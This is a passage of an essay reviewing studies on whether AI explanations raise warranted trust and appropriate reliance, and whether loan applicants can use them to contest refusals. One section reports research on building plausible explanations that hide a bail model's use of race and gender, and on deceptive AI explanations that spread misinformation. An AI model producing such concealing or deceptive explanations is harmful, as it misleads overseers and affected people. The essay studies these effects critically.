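Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. They searched three databases for publications from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords, which gave them 1,305 records to choose from. Their random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study, gives an average of 0.196, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of that size means that explainability accounts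 for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The abstract calls this moderate, but on the scale that Atf and Lewis use, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. (Their discussion gives 0.194 instead, which makes no practical difference.)

The narrow interval is for the average, and individual studies differ much more. Around 78 percent of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible range for the true correlation in a new study of the same kind is about 0.01 to 0.37. Explanations might therefore make almost no difference to trust at one bank and a noticeable difference at another.

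The selection of studies is also open to question. The search would miss an experiment that used only the terms "interpretability" or "transparency". Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how interviews produced a correlation. The other 60 used surveys and questionnaires, where people who like a system may rate it highly on both explainability and trust, even if neither causes the other.

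The average correlation mixes two kinds of influence, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in warranted trust. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement, which tries to make people trust a system by showing them selected information, from trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their definition of trust covers both, so an explanation could raise the correlation whether it fooled people or informed them. A good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust, which would lower the correlation.

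Explanations don't always raise trust. Papenmeier and colleagues found that adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97 percent of the time and didn't change trust in one that was right 3 percent of the time. The explanation therefore reduced warranted trust without reducing unwarranted trust.

### Explanations with no content

In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed when given no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93 percent agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone waiting to use a photocopier.

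Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, also tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. They were split into three groups of ten. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations that mentioned calories and body mass index and gave the app's certainty about its recommendations.

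| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that it recommended for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in a group, the salad result could easily be chance, and the researchers describe their figures without testing them statistically. The full explanations also did somewhat better than the table suggests, since six people who saw them *strongly* agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty explanations. Still, the difference between two people and nine is large for such a small study.

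Eiband and colleagues scripted the app's recommendations in advance instead of using an algorithm, so even the full explanations described a calculation that never took place. Any trust the explanations added could not have depended on how well an algorithm worked.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments include a group that receives empty explanations. Without one, researchers who find that explanations raise trust can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to the word "because". A bank could run the same check. If applicants trust it as much after reading "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" as after reading a list of reasons, their trust does not depend on the reasons.

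Other experiments suggest that people are harder to fool. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any. But participants mostly relied on their own intuition. People tend to have opinions about songs, whereas an applicant reading why an AI rejected her has much less to go on.

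*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people who used an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had seen for themselves. People seem to judge a system partly by whether its explanations look sensible. That protects them from a bad model with strange explanations, but not from a bad model with sensible-looking ones. It also makes them distrust an accurate model that relies on unfamiliar cues.

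### Explanations that hide the real reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced sensible-looking explanations of a bad model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender to predict which defendants were risky. A program then searched for a simple set of rules that closely matched the model's decisions but left out race and gender. The program also favoured facts that people would expect to see, such as whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed a court date.

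The program measured its success by fidelity, which is how often the explanation and the model give the same answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Suppose every applicant from one postcode has a store card and nobody else does. If a model refuses everyone from that postcode and no one else, the explanation "it refuses people with store cards" matches all its decisions. Real facts about people rarely match so exactly, but an explanation can combine several permitted facts as a substitute for a forbidden one.

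Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a misleading explanation of a model on people with expertise in law and criminal justice. Those who saw it were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the rules the model actually used. If this figure is a ratio of the shares of people who trusted the model, at most about one in ten of those who saw the actual rules did. The figure doesn't show how much the experts would have trusted the model with no explanation.

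The experts' trust in the model depended largely on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, which is a reasonable way to judge a bail model if the rules shown are the ones it actually uses. Their expertise didn't help because the explanation left out what they were looking for. Explanations can also mislead people about factual claims. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive systems with explanations could strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

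### The same explanations for a good AI and a bad one

De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, came close to testing warranted trust directly by varying both the AI's explanations and its accuracy. They recruited 215 people online and analysed data from 211. Participants played a game in which they decided whether to eat each of 12 mushrooms. An AI made a recommendation each time, and players learned after each decision whether they had chosen well.

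Everyone played twice, with a different AI each time. One was right 96 percent of the time in tests. The other was right 60 percent of the time, because the researchers had reversed 30 percent of the labels in its training data. About a third of the players saw no explanations, a third saw LIME attributions, and a third saw counterfactuals. After each game, players rated the AI from 0 to 7 on eight traits, including "reliable", "competent" and "transparent", and the average was their trust score.

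| Explanation | Trust score, averaged over both AIs | Recommendations followed, 96% AI | Recommendations followed, 60% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactual | 4.60 | 84% | 81% |
| LIME | 4.98 | 93% | 75% |

Accuracy affected players' trust more than explanations did. The good AI got an average trust score of 5.34 and the bad one 4.05. LIME added about half a point compared with no explanation, while counterfactuals made no reliable difference. The researchers found no sign that LIME's effect depended on whether players used the good or the bad AI. The extra trust therefore looks like induced trust, since the bad AI received it too.

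This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, "transparent" is one of the eight traits in the trust score. A player who rated the AI four points higher for transparency and the same for everything else would have a trust score half a point higher, as much as LIME added. Second, when the researchers asked players directly how much they trusted the AI, LIME again had an advantage of 0.48, but this time it could have been due to chance.

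In their choices, players who saw LIME explanations followed the good AI more often than the other players did and the bad AI less often, whereas players without explanations followed both equally often. The paper's abstract warns that explanations seem to lead to overreliance when an AI's performance is in doubt, but these figures suggest the opposite. De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that the explanations showed players how uncertain the bad AI's recommendations were. If so, the LIME group may have given higher scores on the questionnaires partly because they felt better informed, and a researcher who had only those scores would have concluded that LIME had misled them. The figures don't separate the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones, so they can't show whether the recommendations players rejected were the wrong ones.

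At the end of each game, players could also let the AI make the next decision for them. Explanations had no significant effect on how many did. With the bad AI, players were less willing to delegate when the penalty for poisoning was more severe.

### Accepting an unfavourable court decision

The players could see whether the mushrooms had poisoned them, but people who lose a court case or are refused a loan usually get no such feedback. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

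On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These differences are big, but the midpoint of the scale is 4, so people with explanations were roughly neutral about the process and on average still leaned towards an appeal.

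According to the press release, the groups differed only in the explanation. The release includes no comparison between sound and mistaken rulings. The results therefore show that explanations make people more willing to accept a ruling, but not whether this effect depends on the ruling being right.

In a hypothetical example, a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and 60 percent of the losers appeal. After the court starts explaining how its AI works, 45 percent of the losers appeal.

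| | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Explanation reassures everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Explanation helps people spot mistakes | 360 | 90 | 450 |

Total appeals fall by 150 in both cases, but 15 more wrong rulings stand if the explanation reassures everyone equally, while 30 fewer stand if it helps people spot mistakes. A court that looked only at total appeals or average trust could not tell which had happened. It would also have little reason to find out, because fewer appeals would save it time and money either way.

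The researchers think explanations raised trust because they made the process seem fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Respect has some value of its own, since someone who loses a case fairly is better off if she feels the court took her seriously. But a court can write just as respectfully to someone it has wronged, and so can a bank in a refusal letter.

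The experiment looked only at people who imagined they had lost, and they might react differently to a real loss. Trust is also hardest to win from people who lose. In a separate online experiment with 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources, Pfeuffer and co-authors found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of trust, ahead of the system's transparency.

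## Do explanations help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice?

To find out whether explanations help people spot mistakes, researchers have to look separately at what people do with right advice and with wrong advice. Counting only a court's appeals or asking a bank's loan officers how much they trust a model can't show this. In the usual experiment, a person decides a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again.

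In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues defined two rates for experiments of this kind. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

switching rate = (wrong first answers that the person changed to follow right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

holding rate = (right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice).

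Schemmer and colleagues call the first rate relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Neither rate counts cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. He first reviews them with only the AI's advice. After forgetting that round, he reviews them again with both the advice and explanations.

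| First answers | Cases | Finally right, advice alone | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI both right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 77 |

With the advice alone, his switching rate (15/25) and his holding rate (6/10) are both 60 percent. With explanations, his switching rate rises to 80 percent and his holding rate falls to 20 percent. He gets one more decision right, so a bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped a little. But he now resists wrong advice in only two of the ten cases where his own judgment was right, and the bank presumably kept an officer in the process to catch the AI's mistakes.

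The officer would do better still by always following the AI, which would get 80 decisions right, compared with 65 when he decides alone. The AI is right in 25 of the 35 cases in which the two disagree, so anything that makes him follow it more will tend to raise his accuracy. With a worse AI, the same change in behaviour would do harm. Suppose only the AI were right in ten cases and only the officer in 25. If he went from following right advice and rejecting wrong advice 60 percent of the time each in these cases to following 80 percent of the right advice and rejecting 20 percent of the wrong advice, his accuracy would fall from 76 to 68 percent.

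The two rates judge reliance by outcomes, which is a weakness in lending because a loan officer can't know the outcome when he decides. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by outcomes means that the officer should have followed the advice in the first case and rejected it in the second, although he could not tell the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether he relied on the one he could expect to do better, himself or the AI.

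Their objection means nobody should expect a holding rate of 100 percent on loans, since some of the AI's mistakes are bad luck. The objection matters much less when comparing two groups of officers who see the same applications, because both groups face the same bad luck. Still, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish whether such measures are valid across fields.

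### A small average benefit

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people made either-or decisions. People who had both advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, in comparisons involving 4,589 participants. But they outperformed people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), in comparisons involving 7,706 participants.

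In two of the recent experiments described below, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On that scale, people who get advice with an explanation are about six points more accurate than people working alone, and about one point more accurate than people who get advice without an explanation.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated how much flaws in each study could have biased its result, for example because the researchers left more than a tenth of participants out of the analysis or didn't say how they had assigned people to groups. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07, which could also be due to chance.

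The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. Feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. A bank therefore has little reason to expect its officers to become more accurate if it replaces feature attributions with counterfactuals.

Combining a person with an AI often gives disappointing results, even without explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 synthesis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The officer in the example fits this pattern. The AI's advice raises his score from 65 to 76 or 77, but the AI alone would have scored 80.

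An average benefit close to zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they have two effects that nearly cancel out, as in the example. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show which is true, but experiments that count cases of right and wrong advice separately can.

### People follow more of everything

Early experiments suggested that explanations make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues published the best-known one in 2021, using tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, including logic questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. According to Fok and Weld, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, without an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) add in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance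 on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations seemed to increase reliance on both right and wrong advice, even when humans had written them.

Explanations did not clearly help clinicians reject wrong advice. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

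In the most relevant recent experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people recruited online judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision, saw advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and then decided again. One group got only the advice. A second could also look at five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the application and seeing the new prediction. The other three groups got the same explanations, each through a different chatbot. One chatbot used menus, another steered people toward the features that had influenced their first decision, and the third used the language model GPT-4 to answer questions in free text.

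| Support | Switching rate | Holding rate | Decisions right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with menus | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that took up people's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Chatbot with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four kinds of support reliably lowered the holding rate, and only the chatbot with menus reliably raised the switching rate. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who could question a language model took almost three times as long as those with the advice alone and got about one more decision in a hundred right, but they almost never kept their own right answers when the AI disagreed. They also had the least accurate idea of which features influenced the AI's advice.

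He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding and that fluent conversation strengthened it, though the experiment didn't test this directly. The participants weren't loan officers, and each person's holding rate depended on three cases at most, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. But the drop appeared in four separate groups of about 60 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

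GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might explain the AI better. In a 2026 experiment with GPT-5.1, Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The model had judged each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

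The table shows how participants treated right and wrong advice, but not what they would have decided alone, because they didn't answer before seeing the advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
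| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy rises from row to row, but almost entirely because people agreed with the AI more often. Across the whole experiment, they rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. The AI was right about 75 percent of the cars, so every group would have done better by always following it. Explanations considered by themselves did less harm than the separate assessments. They reliably improved accuracy, and although people rejected wrong advice less often, the drop was small enough to be chance. But Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

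Showing people the separate assessments had an effect only when the assessments agreed with each other. It then raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71 to 80 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 38 to 25 percent. People treated agreement as confirmation, but it did not make the AI more likely to be right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments matched. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

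Examples can have a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only feature attributions. They also kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically reliable, but their estimated sizes range from about 1 percent or less to 25 percent or more.

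### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is closer to a choice than a fixed human weakness. People weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may as well do the task themselves or accept the advice. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

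In five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some people, the interface also highlighted a path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it with their eyes could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced this overreliance and made people more accurate. Every maze used the same kind of explanation, but it saved people a lot of work only in the large ones.

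The path also had to be easy to follow. When the interface described the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. Another 15 people saw large mazes in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error very easy to see. On average, they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. That group is small, but the result makes sense because few people will knowingly choose a wrong answer.

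People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, someone who checks every suggestion can gain at most 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate. At the lower rate the most they can gain is a fifth of a cent, which is hardly worth studying a large maze for. Similarly, an officer whose bank rewards him for the number of files he closes has little reason to check the AI's advice.

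Fok and Weld apply a similar idea to the whole field, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, so the reader can see that the answer is right. In another, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines. The reader learns what influenced the AI but not whether the reviewer changed their mind by the end.

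They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. These five tasks were mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence worked just as well without the explanation. One of the 24 was about lending.

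The split is impressively clear, but it may be exaggerated because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took and, in most cases, registered their predictions beforehand. The newer results about cars and loans are compatible with the account. Mishra and colleagues think their explanations failed to help people detect errors because the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict and added no evidence about the car. But neither experiment varied how hard the advice was to check, so neither tests the account directly.

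If the account is right, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for a single decision. An AI might find the exit of a maze by a method nobody understands and then draw a valid path to it. The path would prove the answer even if the AI hadn't used it to find the exit. But an unfaithful explanation would still be useless to a regulator who wants to know what a lending model bases its decisions on.

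Loan predictions are hard to check this way. No explanation lets a loan officer verify that an applicant will fall behind on her payments within two years, because it hasn't happened yet. He can verify some of the facts behind the prediction. If an explanation shows that her low income counted heavily against her, he can compare the figure with her payslips in less than a minute and may discover that it dates from her parental leave. A list of attributions could show him which figure to check first, but it doesn't help him judge whether the model has given a correct figure the right weight.

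### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the advice. For example, the interface might make people wait before it shows an explanation. In a 2021 experiment described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance. But the measures also made people follow less of the right advice, and people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

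Cognitive forcing can therefore have the opposite drawback to explanations. Of the officer's 100 cases, if it led him to switch in only 12 of the 25 where he should and hold firm in eight of the ten where he should, he would get 55 + 12 + 8 = 75 right. That is slightly fewer than with the advice alone, even though he would catch two more of the AI's mistakes. A bank might accept that trade if a wrong refusal is much worse than the average mistake, but it would have to decide this deliberately.

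The loan experiment suggests that deciding first is not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. All of He and colleagues' participants chose an answer and named the three features that influenced it most before they saw any advice. Those who then saw explanations still gave up most of the right answers that the AI disagreed with. Results did not differ significantly between the chatbot that reminded people of their own reasons and the one that didn't.

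Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had more success by intervening only when people seemed likely to go wrong. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant answered 30 questions with a simulated AI. After each question, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher.

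When someone's trust rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. When highly trusting people had at first disagreed with the AI, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer, and people rejected its right advice less often. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

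In the science task, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced their mistakes about when to follow the AI, even though the delay gave them no new information. Telling distrustful people that "the AI is thinking" for ten seconds before showing its answer had no effect.

These are the most encouraging results for cognitive forcing so far, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each. A bank would also struggle to copy the method, because participants learned within seconds whether the AI had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait two years to find out. The method also requires an estimate of how much the person trusts the AI, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour instead of asking them, the estimates weren't accurate enough to use. The ten-second pause would be the easiest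 part to adopt, though an officer who sees it on every file may learn to wait it out.

### Showing the evidence

An interface can also show people the documents that are supposed to support the AI's conclusion and let them judge for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 people who checked eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labeled each claim true or false, with a level of certainty, and was right about half of the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

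| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

People told right advice from wrong fairly well, and the explanations made no reliable difference in either direction. They did not cause the overreliance seen in the loan experiment, and Warren and colleagues think the documents protected people from it. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment, people who had to follow links to outside pages clicked on one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. This fits the account that people check more when checking takes less effort, since reading a text in the same window is easier than leaving the task to find it.

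The experiment can't establish that the documents made the difference, because every group had them. People could also see how certain the AI was, and they used 63 percent of its high-certainty verdicts but only 47 percent of its low-certainty ones. Choosing "do more research" was an easy way to avoid deciding, since nobody had to do the research. A loan officer can ask for another document but eventually has to approve or refuse the loan.

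People who saw an explanation also seemed to check less of the evidence. In the two groups with explanations, 55 and 57 percent opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent in the group without. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because explanations that quoted the documents often made further reading unnecessary, but it could do harm if an explanation misquoted them. People didn't always judge the documents carefully either. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

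A bank could try the same thing by showing the applicant's payslips and her letter about parental leave beside the score. To learn whether this worked, the bank would need to compare officers who saw the documents with officers who saw the score without them, and count the right and wrong scores separately.

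## Can people use an explanation to challenge a decision?

A loan officer can learn from hundreds of applications which of a model's scores to doubt, but an applicant he refuses knows only her own case. She didn't choose the model, and nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. She can't overrule the score, but she can try to get a better result next time or argue that this one was wrong.

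### Why the bank might owe her an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people need explanations to act on their own behalf, which it calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in an institution's rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Lenders often have this kind of power, since many people can't buy a home without credit.

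Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. He had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test in the applications. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that even if Behm needed only evidence, most people in his position also need an explanation, because they don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't see what was wrong with using the test. They need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant so that they can dispute it.

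Explaining every decision in detail would be expensive, so Vredenburgh asks institutions only for a general account of their rules and the reasons for them, and for free expert help in using it. The Australian government, for example, used a program to look for welfare fraud. The program assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case. A general account helps people challenge a faulty rule, but it is less help to an applicant when a bank has applied a sensible rule to the wrong facts.

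Cheon bases the applicant's claim to an explanation on warranted trust instead. Like von Eschenbach, Cheon thinks this trust depends on both the software and the people and procedures around it. Cheon also thinks stronger reasons, such as a more accurate medical diagnosis, can outweigh the duty to explain.

Robbins thinks explanations should go to the people who use algorithms, and objects that an applicant refused a loan can't judge whether her debt-to-income ratio was a good reason to refuse her. Cheon answers that the applicant may need an explanation even if she also needs background knowledge. The applicant can also check some things without knowing anything about lending, such as whether the debts are hers. But an explanation can warrant her trust only if it would change, or at least make her suspicious, when the bank had the wrong facts.

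### Finding the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations so that people could understand a decision, have grounds to contest it, and know what to change next time, all without having to understand the model.

A computer finds a counterfactual by reversing the usual training procedure. Training adjusts the model to fit the data, whereas this search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the application. It looks for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

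λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered one, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second penalizes moving away from the real application. The program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

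The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over all the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between applicants' values for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it means that a change of €4,000 counts for less if incomes vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

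### A default that belongs to someone else

Suppose a bank's model gives two points for every €1,000 of income, subtracts 30 points for a recorded default, and approves applicants with at least 50 points. An applicant earns €36,000 and has never missed a payment, but her file contains a default by another woman with the same name.

The median absolute deviation for income is €8,000. For defaults it is zero, because most applicants have none. The bank can't divide by zero, so it has to choose a scale itself, and it counts removing a default as a distance of 1.

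| Version of the application | Income | Defaults | Score | Distance from the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the bank has it | €36,000 | 1 | 42 (refused) | 0 |
| Higher income | €40,000 | 1 | 50 (approved) | 0.5 |
| Default removed | €36,000 | 0 | 72 (approved) | 1 |

The bank therefore tells her that €4,000 more income would have been enough. This describes the model correctly, and she might spend a year working extra shifts because of it. But her real score is 72, well above the cutoff, and nothing in the explanation would make her suspect this.

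If the bank had set the distance for removing a default at 0.4, the program would have suggested that change instead, and she would have spotted the mistake at once. Whether she discovers the mistake therefore depends on an arbitrary setting. Many programs suggest only changes that applicants can make, so they would never suggest removing a past default.

The program must also treat a default as all or nothing. When Wachter and colleagues tried their method on law students' records, which coded race as 0 or 1, it first produced fractional and negative values for race. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Without that fix, the nearest approval for the applicant would require removing about a quarter of a default.

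The simplest way to expose the error is to show her the facts on file and the source of each. A line such as "one default, telephone company, March 2024" would be enough. If the default appears only as part of a composite risk score, like the one that counted against applicant 1272, she also needs the records behind that score.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reach the same conclusion about a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual that mentioned the ratio could reveal the mistake, but nobody can predict which facts will be wrong, so the bank should confirm the whole record with her. Giving her several different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues also recommend, would improve her chances of finding the mistake, but only if one of them mentioned the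 wrong entry.

### Which refusals should a bank overturn?

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on getting a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations give people too little information to contest a decision even by the bank's own standards. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has set a minimum chance of repayment.

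An explanation can conflict with common sense, as when LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict establishes at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved someone just like her who earned €100 more. If two people this similar should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the other person rather than rejecting her.

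They think other evidence can justify reversing a decision. The clearest example is proof that the applicant's file contains an error. If she proves that the default isn't hers, and the model approves her without it, the bank would have to doubt its own model to uphold the refusal.

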